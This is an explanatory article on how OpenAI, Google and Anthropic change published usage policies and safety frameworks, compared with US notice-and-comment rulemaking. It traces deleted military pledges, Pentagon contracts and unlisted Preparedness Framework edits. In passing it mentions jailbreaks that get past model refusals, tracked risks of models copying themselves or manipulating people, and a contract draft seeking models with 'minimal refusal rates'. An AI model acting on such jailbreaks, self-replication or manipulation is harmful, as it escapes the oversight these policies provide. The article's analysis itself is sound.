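# Notice periods and silent edits to AI companies' published policies

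## Company policies, silent edits and the notice-and-comment model

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish rules for themselves and their customers, including which uses of a model they forbid and which dangerous abilities they test for before a release. The companies adopted most of these rules voluntarily and can rewrite them. They announce some changes on their news pages. Other changes appear only on the policy page, and outsiders learn of them from reporters or by comparing archived copies.

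US federal agencies also write rules that other people have to plan around, and since 1946 a statute has governed how they change them. An agency must normally publish its proposal, take comments, give reasons and wait at least 30 days before the new rule takes effect. People who dislike unannounced edits could reasonably ask the same of AI companies. Whether such a duty would have constrained the edits companies have actually made depends on what the policies are, who controls them, and what gives the agency procedure its force.

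### The policies

A usage policy is a company's published rules for how customers may use its AI models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including people using another firm's app that runs on Anthropic's model, Claude. It bans weapons design, for example, and sets conditions on high-risk uses. A qualified person must review a medical or credit recommendation before anyone relies on it. A Safeguards Team enforces the policy and can throttle, suspend or terminate a customer's access. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) work in much the same way.

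Each company can also permit a forbidden use without editing its published policy. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions by contract to the missions of some government customers, if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI grants chosen partners case-by-case exceptions, and gives national security, intelligence and law enforcement work as an example. A duty that applies only to edits will not cover these arrangements, because the published text stays the same.

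A safety framework is a company's published account of the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards it promises. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. A typical framework sets a threshold, such as a model's ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon, and commits the company to stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, dates the first framework to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, nine of which set conditions for halting a model's deployment.

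Statements of principle are the loosest kind of published policy. They include Google's AI Principles, OpenAI's Principles for National Security Partnerships, and the constitution in which Anthropic describes the values it wants its models to have. The kinds can overlap. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote its national security principles into its usage policy, so they are now conditions of access for customers who want to do national security work.

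### Who can change them, and who relies on them

Safety frameworks have the most formal amendment procedures. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic set up the Trust as a body of five people with no financial stake in the company and the power to choose a growing share of its board. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group also advises OpenAI's leadership on deployment decisions, and the leadership makes the final decision.

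At Microsoft, the Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews any update before the company adopts it. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has an internal board that proposes changes and an executive committee that approves them. Magic, a startup that builds coding models, requires board approval "with input from external security and AI safety advisers" to raise its capability threshold, which would loosen its policy. But METR collected the passages on updating from all twelve frameworks, and none offers the public a chance to comment on a change before the company adopts it.

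Usage policies have even less procedure. OpenAI's policy does not name an officer or committee that must approve edits. Anthropic reserves the power to change its policy in one sentence: "We will update our policy as our technology and the associated risks evolve".

Outsiders still rely on these policies, and customers have the most immediate reason to, because a firm that has built a product on another company's model can lose access if that company bans what the product does. Anthropic therefore offers to email customers when its usage policy changes, and OpenAI has a similar sign-up form. Lawyers also read the policies closely, and sometimes misread them. When OpenAI revised its usage policy in October 2025, some lawyers celebrated what they took to be a ban on AI legal advice. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reported that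 the update was closer to a change of wording, and that ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request. A marked-up copy with a sentence explaining the change might have prevented the mistake.

Most people who rely on the text of a safety framework are not customers. The essay *responsible scaling policy v3*, by someone who worked out the idea of such policies with METR in 2023, lists creating "forcing functions" as their first goal. If a company has stated publicly that it cannot safely train a model with a certain ability until certain protections are in place, it has a reason to build those protections quickly. Researchers, legislators and the public can then hold the company to what it wrote. This pressure weakens if the company can relax its requirements as soon as they become inconvenient, and weakens further if nobody notices the change. These readers usually have no contract with the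 company, so they cannot sue it for breach.

### Silent, logged and announced edits

A silent edit is a change of substance that the company neither announces nor records where readers would see it. OpenAI made one on January 10, 2024, when it removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses. The changelog on its policy page has an entry for that date, but it describes only an update "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". The edit still counts as silent because the entry doesn't mention that the ban was removed.

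A logged edit is one that the company records in a changelog or a redline (a copy with the differences marked) but does not otherwise announce. Anthropic (2026) keeps a page of RSP versions with short explanations and, for most of the recent ones, redlines. The May 26, 2026 entry includes a revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anyone who checks the page can find the change and compare the wording.

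OpenAI publicly announced its new Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025, in a separate post that summarized the changes. This was a good deal more than a changelog line, but it was not advance notice, which means publishing a proposed change before it takes effect. The post presented a finished framework and gave no later start date.

Whether an edit loosens or tightens a policy is separate from how openly the company makes it. A loosening edit permits something the company used to forbid or lowers a requirement, and a tightening edit does the reverse. One update can do both. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the Anthropic usage policy that took effect in November 2026 bans networks of fake websites meant to sway AI answers. It also ends a blanket ban on personalized vote targeting and removes journalism from the list of high-risk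 uses.

### How section 553 works

Notice-and-comment rulemaking is the procedure in section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act. It matters because agency rules made with authority from Congress bind the public with the force of statutes, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2016) explains. The section is short, and the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* reproduces it.

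The agency first publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice must give the time, place and nature of the proceedings, the legal authority for the rule, and either the substance of the proposal or "a description of the subjects and issues involved", so the agency does not strictly have to publish a full draft. Interested people can then submit written data, views or arguments. Section 553 sets no minimum length for this comment period.

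After considering the relevant comments, the agency publishes the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. The statute's text requires no more than this, but courts have since required agencies to answer significant comments. The agency must publish the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect, in addition to the comment period. Repeal follows the same procedure, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so an agency cannot simply delete a rule.

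Notice and comment has many exceptions. Section 553 does not apply at all to military or foreign affairs functions, or to matters of agency personnel, grants or contracts. The notice requirement does not cover "general statements of policy" or rules about an agency's own organization. An agency can also skip notice and comment for "good cause" if it finds them "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest" and includes that finding and brief reasons in the rule. Agencies use this exception regularly.

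The 30-day wait has its own exceptions, including one for good cause. In *American Federation of Government Emp., AFL CIO v. Block*, an appeal from a 1979 ruling, the court treated notice of a proposal and publication 30 days ahead as distinct requirements, each with its own good-cause exception. The wait also does not apply to a rule that "relieves a restriction". That makes sense if the wait is meant to give regulated people time to adjust, since they don't need a month to adjust to the lifting of a restriction.

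Section 553, applied word for word to AI companies, would require no final wait for an edit that loosens a policy. That exception makes much less sense for AI policies than for agency rules, because the worrying edits are often the ones that lift a ban, and the people with most at stake are those the ban protected. A safety framework that its owner calls a "living document" might also escape the notice requirement, as a mere statement of policy.

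Courts enforce the procedure. A person harmed by a rule can sue, and the Act directs courts to set aside agency action taken without the procedure the law requires. A judge can reject an agency's claim of good cause. An agency that skips a required step therefore risks losing even a sensible rule.

Unless a law provides for it, a court can't overturn a private company's policy change because the public had no chance to comment. If OpenAI changes its usage policy overnight, the new text takes effect. Legislatures have begun to address a small part of this gap. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large AI developers to publish any material change to their safety framework, with a justification, within 30 days of making it, but it doesn't require notice beforehand.

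The notice-and-comment comparison also fits safety frameworks less well than usage policies. An agency makes rules for other people, much as a company does when it writes a usage policy for its customers. In a safety framework, the company writes rules for itself, so every edit that loosens the framework eases a restriction on the company.

### The 30-day rule

A vague demand for "more notice" is hard to test against real cases. The 30-day rule is a specimen made for this reference to give the question a definite form. It is not an existing law, and no company has adopted it. It has four clauses:

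1. At least 30 days before a change of substance to a published policy takes effect, the company publishes the full new text, a marked-up copy showing every difference from the old text, and its reasons.
2. During those 30 days anyone may send comments, and the company publishes its answers to the main points before the change takes effect.
3. Until the change takes effect, the company obeys the old text, both in its own conduct and in what it allows customers to do.
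4. In an emergency the company may change the text at once, provided it publishes the change together with an explanation of the emergency.

The fourth clause is a narrower version of section 553's good-cause exception. It covers cases like a newly discovered form of misuse that the company needs to ban the same day. The specimen is otherwise stricter than section 553, because it requires the full text and has no exemption for edits that loosen restrictions or for statements of policy.

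The rule is weaker than agency notice and comment in that its comment period and waiting period run together. An agency takes comments on a proposal before it settles the final rule, whereas the company has already written the text it means to adopt, which makes it easier to treat the comments as a formality. The rule also names no enforcer, and the company makes the initial decision about what counts as a substantive change or an emergency.

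### Knowledge, time and a binding old text

Notice could give outsiders three things, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others. The easiest to provide is knowledge that the text changed, and how. A good changelog is enough for that, even if the change takes effect immediately.

Time means the interval between learning of a change and the change taking effect. Anthropic published its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) on October 8, and the policy took effect on November 12, so customers had 35 days to rework a product and critics had the same period to object.

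The third is a duty to obey the old text until the new one takes effect. If a company announced that it would lift a ban next month but stopped enforcing it today, outsiders would know about the change and, on paper, have time to respond, but the forbidden use would already have begun. OpenAI's *We’re updating our Usage Policies* (2026) announced the company's latest policy with an effective date of November 20 and added that "until then, the previous version remains in effect". The changelog had recorded the change on October 21, 30 days earlier. The announcement did not invite comments, and OpenAI's commitment to the old version was voluntary and could not be enforced by anyone outside the company.

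A developer facing an edit that tightens a policy mostly needs time, but someone who objects to a loosening edit needs more. If a company wants to sell to a customer whose use it currently forbids, critics who learn of the edit afterward can only complain about a contract the company has already signed. Advance notice lets them complain before it signs, but the work can still start unless the old text remains binding. Even then, the delay lasts only 30 days, and the company can avoid it by using its power to grant an exception. After the 30 days, the company can adopt the edit exactly as first written.

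## Military and weapons pledges at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI dropped a published promise about military work in January 2024, and Google did the same in February 2025. In both cases reporters, rather than the company, pointed out the removal. Both companies have since agreed to let the Pentagon use their models on classified networks. A notice rule for published policies would have limited reach here, because by 2026 the terms the Pentagon cared about were in contracts. OpenAI has published extracts from its contract, while Google's terms are known mainly from press reports.

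### OpenAI's rewrite

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". OpenAI then replaced the list of examples with a general rule against harm. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* first reported the change on January 12, and The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* published screenshots of both versions.

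| | Until January 10, 2024 | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | No "activity that has high risk of physical harm" | Don't "use our service to harm yourself or others" |
| Weapons | No "weapons development" | Don't "develop or use weapons" |
| Military | No "military and warfare" uses | No mention |

The edit loosened the policy in some ways but also extended the weapons example to cover using weapons as well as developing them. Most of what an army does, however, is not weapons work. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that the new wording left room for OpenAI to support military operations as long as it avoided weapons development in a narrow sense. The Information reported that the military could now use OpenAI's models for tasks such as writing software or helping analysts interpret data.

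OpenAI presented the changes as an effort to write more plainly. The Independent's *OpenAI* quotes a company blog post that called the new policies "more readable". Neither that line nor the changelog entry mentioned the military. According to The Information, the change went mostly unnoticed until The Intercept reported it two days after it took effect.

OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember because ordinary users could now build their own custom chatbots. He declined to say whether the new rule against harm covered all military use, but said that nobody, including the military, could use the technology to develop or use weapons, injure people, destroy property or break into computer systems.

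Felix gave a different reason in a later email. He wrote that OpenAI wanted to pursue some "national security use cases that align with our mission", including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The update, he wrote, was meant to provide clarity "and the ability to have these discussions". The Intercept received this statement after publishing its article and added it on January 16.

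OpenAI may have edited the policy both to make it more readable and to take on national security work, but only the second reason explains why it removed the ban on military use. OpenAI gave that reason only after reporters found the change, and the changelog still lists only readability.

### Enforcement of the old ban

It is unclear how much the old ban had prevented. Eight months before the rewrite, The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023) described a conference where an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes maps and satellite images for the US military and spy agencies, talked about using tools like ChatGPT. Both the old ban and the policy's separate ban on high-risk government decision-making seemed to rule this out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, passed the reporter's questions to a spokesperson, who sent a link to the policy and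 declined to comment on how OpenAI would enforce it.

Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and resold its tools. In October 2023, while OpenAI's ban was still in place, Microsoft gave a presentation at a Pentagon training seminar on how the military could use ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E for tasks from document analysis to machine maintenance. The Intercept later revealed the presentation in a report that Progressive Hub republished. The Intercept's January 2024 review of custom chatbots also suggested that some US military personnel were already using ChatGPT for paperwork.

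None of this proves that OpenAI ignored its own rule. Felix's second email is some evidence that the rule constrained the company, because it implies that the old wording got in the way of talks OpenAI wanted to have. OpenAI would also have had less reason to delete the ban if it had been content to leave it unenforced. Outsiders can say only that the ban probably affected which deals OpenAI felt able to discuss, and that its effect on customers is unknown.

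### Google's AI Principles

Google's promise grew out of a staff revolt. In 2018 the company worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. As Nolan (2026) recounts, hundreds of employees signed an open letter against the contract, several resigned, and Google eventually decided not to renew it. That June, Google published its AI Principles, with a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue". The list had four entries:

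- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm, with an allowance for cases where the benefits substantially outweigh the risks
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Google called these principles "concrete standards" that would govern its research and business decisions. They were narrower than OpenAI's ban, because Google said in the same post that it would keep working with militaries on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

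On February 4, 2025, Google removed the list. It announced an update to the principles the same day in *Responsible AI*, a long post by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. Most of the post covered an annual progress report and a new version of the Frontier Safety Framework. A section near the end introduced "three core tenets" for the AI Principles: bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. It did not mention that the list was gone. Google also added a line at the top of the 2018 post saying that it had updated the principles, and left the old pledges visible underneath.

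Bloomberg's reporters worked from screenshots of the earlier page (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). When they asked for comment, a spokesperson sent them the blog post. The news agency AFP got the same reply, according to its story in Fortune (2025). The removal therefore counts as a silent edit inside an announced update. Google left readers to find the change by comparing the old post with the new page, though OpenAI's readers could not work out what had changed from a changelog line.

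Google's new tenets keep some of the old content in softer form. The company still says it will stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and that it will weigh whether benefits substantially outweigh risks. The new tenets contain no equivalent of the old, specific pledges on weapons and surveillance.

The post explained the update by saying that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks, and that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Hassabis and Manyika wrote that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. The mention of national security is the closest they came to explaining the missing weapons pledge. Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer,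 was a little more direct at a staff meeting, where he said that a lot had changed since 2018 and that it was good for society for Google to have a role in "those conversations" (HR Grapevine, 2025).

### What the reactions changed

Google's edit quickly drew criticism. Executives answered more than 190 questions from staff at the meeting, which also covered the company's workforce policies. Tracy Pizzo Frey, who had spent five years putting the original principles into practice at Google Cloud, told VentureBeat that every apparent removal of guardrails creates more distrust. Amnesty International (2025) called the decision a shame and a dangerous precedent.

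US senators Edward Markey, Jeff Merkley and Peter Welch wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on February 19. In the letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2025), they quoted the four deleted pledges and noted that the accompanying post had not mentioned them. They asked whether Google was already developing AI weapons and set a March 7 deadline for answers. They also asked Google to commit to consulting workers, experts and affected communities before any AI development that conflicted with the 2018 principles. This would have been similar to a comment period, but for individual projects instead of changes to the policy.

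Google did not restore the pledges. In its February 2026 responsibility report, Google (2026) said that the AI Principles as updated in 2025 still guided its work. OpenAI did not restore its military ban either, although press attention led the company to give a fuller explanation.

These reactions all came after the changes were made, so they are weak evidence about what advance notice would have done. Critics who learn of a finished edit have to persuade a company to reverse itself in public, which is harder than persuading it to drop a proposal. They may also put in less effort because they expect to lose. But Google and OpenAI may have been determined to make the changes even after a month of complaints. Two cases without notice are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

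Two episodes at Google offer a slightly better test of whether objecting early can change a decision, though both concern contracts rather than the wording of a policy. In 2018 staff objected to Project Maven and the company gave way. In April 2026 more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse a classified contract that Google was still negotiating. The Next Web reported that Google signed it a day later. The second group objected before the decision was final, as notice is supposed to allow, but did not stop the contract.

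By 2026, however, Google had a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and had made its Gemini models available to three million Pentagon personnel, according to The Next Web. It had also removed the pledge that the protesters could have pointed to. One day is also very little time to organize opposition, even with hundreds of signatures. The 2026 letter therefore shows that early objection can fail, but it is weak evidence of how a public 30-day period would have gone.

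### From policy pages to contracts

OpenAI's government work grew in stages after the edit. In October 2024, OpenAI (2024) described its collaboration with DARPA on defending critical networks, a project with the US Agency for International Development to reduce paperwork, and a research partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory. It also said that over "the past several months" it had developed a framework for assessing national security partnerships, with a formal review by its product policy and national security teams. OpenAI therefore built much of its internal process after it had deleted the public rule.

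In June 2025 OpenAI's head of federal partnerships said she was working on projects with the national laboratories, the Defense Department, the intelligence community and the defense industry (The Washington Times, 2025). That summer OpenAI signed a prototype contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million over two years. Google, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also agreed in 2025 to build military prototypes. These details come from The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), which drew on contract papers the outlet obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit.

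In early 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to extend these agreements to its classified networks and make the models available for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic asked for contract terms that prohibited using its model for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and says the deal collapsed when the Pentagon refused. The government labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk and moved to ban it from government use. OpenAI reached an agreement on February 27, hours after Anthropic's refusal, according to Tom's Hardware.

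The courts have disagreed about the label. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that a federal judge in California had found it to be unlawful retaliation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it on September 25 over one dissent. Whatever the final ruling, the episode shows how much pressure a customer can put on a company's limits. It also shows that both sides thought the limits belonged in the contract, since Anthropic fought over its wording despite already having a published usage policy.

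The day after the deal, OpenAI published its key clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The post announced three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language is more qualified. It lets the Pentagon use the system for all lawful purposes. It bars the system from directing autonomous weapons by itself only where the law or the Pentagon's own policy already requires human control, so on its face this clause adds nothing to the government's existing rules.

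OpenAI says the contract guards against the government relaxing those rules because it refers to the relevant laws and policies as they exist today. That would be an important protection. But in the published extract, the only policy with a version date is a 2023 Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons, and the clause on human control has no date. The protection might appear elsewhere in the full contract.

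The text also changed within days of the first extract's publication. On March 2 OpenAI said that it and the Pentagon had added an explicit bar on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially bought personal data. OpenAI said the purpose was to make its principles as clear as possible. The timing is the only evidence that public scrutiny prompted the addition. The Intercept (2026) objected that outsiders still had to take the company's word for what the contract did.

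The freedom of information lawsuit shows how hard it is to check. One contract document defined "OpenAI Mission Models" as models built for national security with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that they would rarely turn down a request. OpenAI said that this was a Pentagon draft and that it had rejected the language. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and a government lawyer first confirmed that this one was the executed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The Pentagon has since said that the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. Two parties to the contract deny the clause, and that counts for something, but the matching section of the February 27 agreement is entirely redacted. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as it discloses.)

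Google's classified contract, signed in April 2026, has looser terms by most accounts. It allows "any lawful government purpose". Its language against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight is advisory, and The Decoder reported that legal experts do not consider the safety clauses binding. Google also agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request, while OpenAI says it keeps full control over its own. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, the contract states that Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions.

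The Next Web also reported that in February 2026, a year after deleting its weapons pledge, Google dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone swarms following an internal ethics review. Google therefore still had some limit on weapons work, but outsiders learned of the withdrawal only because Bloomberg reported it.

For military customers, the contract set more of the limits than the published policy did. Limits also came from US law, to which the contract's main clauses defer, and from any filters the company ran. OpenAI's usage policy changelog has no entries between January 29 and October 29, 2025, the period in which the company signed the $200 million prototype deal. It also has none between then and October 21, 2026, a period that includes the classified agreement. A duty to give notice of edits would therefore not have applied to either deal.

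OpenAI's published policy still mattered in 2024, because its ban on military work was so broad that the company wanted to remove it before talking to defense agencies. Once the policy no longer ruled out military work in general, OpenAI could settle the remaining terms in private.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) introduced principles that apply to both existing Pentagon work and new deals. The company held listening sessions with employees and brought in David Kris, a national security expert, to help draft them, but it did not publish a draft. The February red line on autonomous weapons had been unconditional. In the principles, OpenAI says that uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", and that appropriate human judgment does not require a human decision on every action a system takes. OpenAI regards the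 principles as consistent with the red line, but they are closer to what the contract already allowed.

In November, OpenAI wrote these principles into its usage policy, which now bans weapons development, procurement and use, and requires the company's approval for any national security purpose. The case-by-case exceptions remain, and OpenAI told customers that any express permissions in their existing agreements would continue to apply, so the policy alone could give the misleading impression that the company has become stricter since 2024.

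## Changes to safety frameworks at OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies don't negotiate their safety frameworks with a customer, as OpenAI and Google could with the Pentagon over its terms, so outsiders have little besides the published text to hold a company to. OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. Anthropic narrowed a security promise a month later, then replaced most of its framework in February 2026. Both companies published lists of their changes, but a comparison of the old and new versions shows that OpenAI's list was incomplete.

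### OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework

The first Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2023) published as a beta version, covered four kinds of dangerous ability: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to survive, copy itself or do AI research without people. OpenAI graded each from low to critical. It promised to release a model only if the risk was "medium" or below after safeguards, and to keep developing a model only if that risk was "high" or below.

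The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI kept only the top two levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI moved nuclear risks and parts of autonomy to a new group of "research categories", which it studies but does not test for at every release.

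OpenAI announced the new version in a blog post, and the document includes a log of twelve changes. The table compares the two texts and shows where OpenAI disclosed each change.

| Subject | 2023 text | 2025 text | Disclosure | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Tracked, with four risk levels | Left to other policies | Announced | Loosening |
| Release rule | Risk at "medium" or below after safeguards | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" risk | Announced in part | Mixed |
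| Rivals | No provision | OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Announced | Loosening |
| Safety drills | Recommended at least yearly | "Deprioritized" | Logged | Loosening |
| Misaligned models used inside OpenAI | One sentence on alignment | Safeguards before large-scale internal use, at High cyber ability | Logged in general terms | Tightening |
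| Tests of fine-tuned models | Promised for each kind of misuse | Mentioned as an example, for models whose weights OpenAI will release | Silent | Loosening |
| Independent audits | Promised | At OpenAI's discretion | Silent | Loosening |
| Tests during training | Whenever effective computing power more than doubles | At checkpoints OpenAI selects | Silent | Loosening |
| Critical threshold for cyberattacks | Finds exploits "across all software projects" | Finds them in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Silent | Tightening |

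OpenAI introduced its log with the words "key changes include", so it did not claim that the list was complete. The silent rows are still substantive changes that a reader of the log and the blog post would not have learned about. OpenAI made silent edits within an announced update, as Google had done with its AI Principles two months earlier.

### Persuasion and the "medium" rule

Under the 2023 text, a model reached High for persuasion if it could match a "country-wide change agent". It reached Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

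OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category because the framework now covers only severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A tracked risk must also be plausible, measurable, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judged that persuasion did not meet these criteria, and argued that much of the problem needs a response from society as a whole. It said it would handle the rest through its Model Spec (the document that sets out how its models should behave), its ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

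Critics disagreed about OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from its framework. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument for it "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a societal response but thought OpenAI was still responsible for addressing the risk. He also asked o3, an OpenAI model, which recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. A contributor to the forum LessWrong, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought dropping persuasion seemed right but was still somewhat worried about models that manipulate or deceive.

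OpenAI's reasoning is more convincing for ordinary political messaging than for the old Critical level. In 2023 the company described a model at that level as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states and extracting secrets, which would be severe by most definitions. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

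The move also meant that amendments to OpenAI's rules on persuasion no longer went through the Safety Advisory Group's review. OpenAI addressed the subject again in May 2026, when it published a separate document on legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes "harmful manipulation" among its risk tiers. OpenAI (2026) presented it as an account of how its practices match new laws in California and the European Union, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

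The loss of the "medium" level drew more attention in the press. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it took appropriate precautions, although it had previously refused to release anything above "medium risk". This overstates the change, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards. OpenAI could already release a model with dangerous abilities if safeguards lowered its risk score enough.

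OpenAI used to promise to rerun its evaluations on the model with safeguards in place and compare the result with a written definition of medium risk. Now its Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

OpenAI called the old method flawed, and the LessWrong contributor agreed. A safeguarded model usually refuses a direct request for dangerous help, so it scores well, but a determined user may get past the refusal with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat safeguards). Under the new framework, OpenAI examines how well each safeguard works, which is a better way to find this weakness. But the same contributor objected that "sufficiently minimizing" a risk would be the right requirement for any dangerous ability, so the phrase sets no particular standard. The new requirement is therefore vaguer than the old one.

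The company said it deleted the lower levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 text, in which the release rule depended on the medium level, though perhaps no model had yet come close enough for the rule to matter. The log entry explains the removal of two labels but doesn't mention that a release rule was removed with them.

### What OpenAI's list left out

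Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained on X that the company was quietly reducing its safety commitments, citing the testing of fine-tuned models as an example. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on selected examples, which a malicious user could do to make it better at a particular kind of harm.

In 2023 OpenAI promised to run its evaluations on "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", to see the worst case it knew of. In 2025 it promised to test a version of the model that rarely refuses. It mentioned fine-tuning only as an example of how tests should match the access outsiders will have, such as when OpenAI plans to release a model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can retrain it.

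Adler was right about what the log omits. In the closest entry, the sixth, OpenAI promises more detail on how it draws out a model's abilities and says it will consider a range of techniques. A reader would take that for an improvement and would not learn that OpenAI had narrowed a promise.

It is less clear whether the edit itself was a bad idea. Customers who reach a model only through OpenAI's own products cannot retrain it freely, so tests on a specially tuned version may overstate what they could do. But thieves may steal weights that a company never meant to release, and OpenAI concedes in the same document that a single round of testing gives only a lower bound on a model's abilities.

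The old promise may not have constrained OpenAI's testing. The LessWrong contributor wrote that OpenAI had ignored the part about fine-tuned versions. If so, the edit made little difference to the testing, but it removed a sentence that critics could have quoted against the company.

OpenAI weakened its audit commitment as well. In 2023 it said that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations on a schedule set by the Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI works with outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and if suitable evaluators are available. The LessWrong contributor called the new wording "weaker but more honest", because OpenAI had ignored the earlier commitment too. OpenAI also dropped a monthly risk report to its leadership and board without listing the change.

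Two other unlisted edits changed the thresholds. In 2023, a model counted as High if it helped an expert develop any novel chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. Now helping an expert counts only if the novel threat is highly dangerous, and the model is then Critical. Helping an expert develop a less dangerous novel threat no longer meets either threshold. The other edit lowered the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. One way for a model to reach it was to find serious flaws in all software, but now the model needs to find them only in many well-defended systems.

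OpenAI's summary left out at least one change that made the company look more careful, so the omissions may reflect loose writing as much as an attempt to conceal. But it omitted more edits that loosened the framework than edits that tightened it. A full redline would have shown every edit, and readers would not have had to guess at motives.

### The clause on rivals

The clause that lets OpenAI respond to less careful competitors was new in 2025, and OpenAI described it in both the log and the blog post. It applies if another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. Once OpenAI has "rigorously" confirmed this, it may lower its own requirements in that area on three conditions:

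- OpenAI judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is that extra protection on one model prevents less harm if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. A company that holds back anyway takes on the burden of caution and may lose ground to a rival that takes no precautions. The objection is that every company can reason this way about the others, so the least careful developer ends up setting the standard. OpenAI wrote the third condition to avoid such a race to the bottom. The condition does little if the rival has almost no safeguards, since slightly better ones would satisfy it.

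Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause covers Critical systems, but it lets OpenAI lower safeguards, not remove them. The LessWrong contributor welcomed the clause but doubted that OpenAI would stay more protective than its rivals. A company under competitive pressure might cut corners anyway, and a clause that requires it to say so could make doing so easier to admit.

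Like the exceptions in usage policies, the clause poses a problem for a notice rule because OpenAI can lower a requirement without changing the framework's text. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the adjustment, but the framework sets no deadline for doing so and requires no waiting period.

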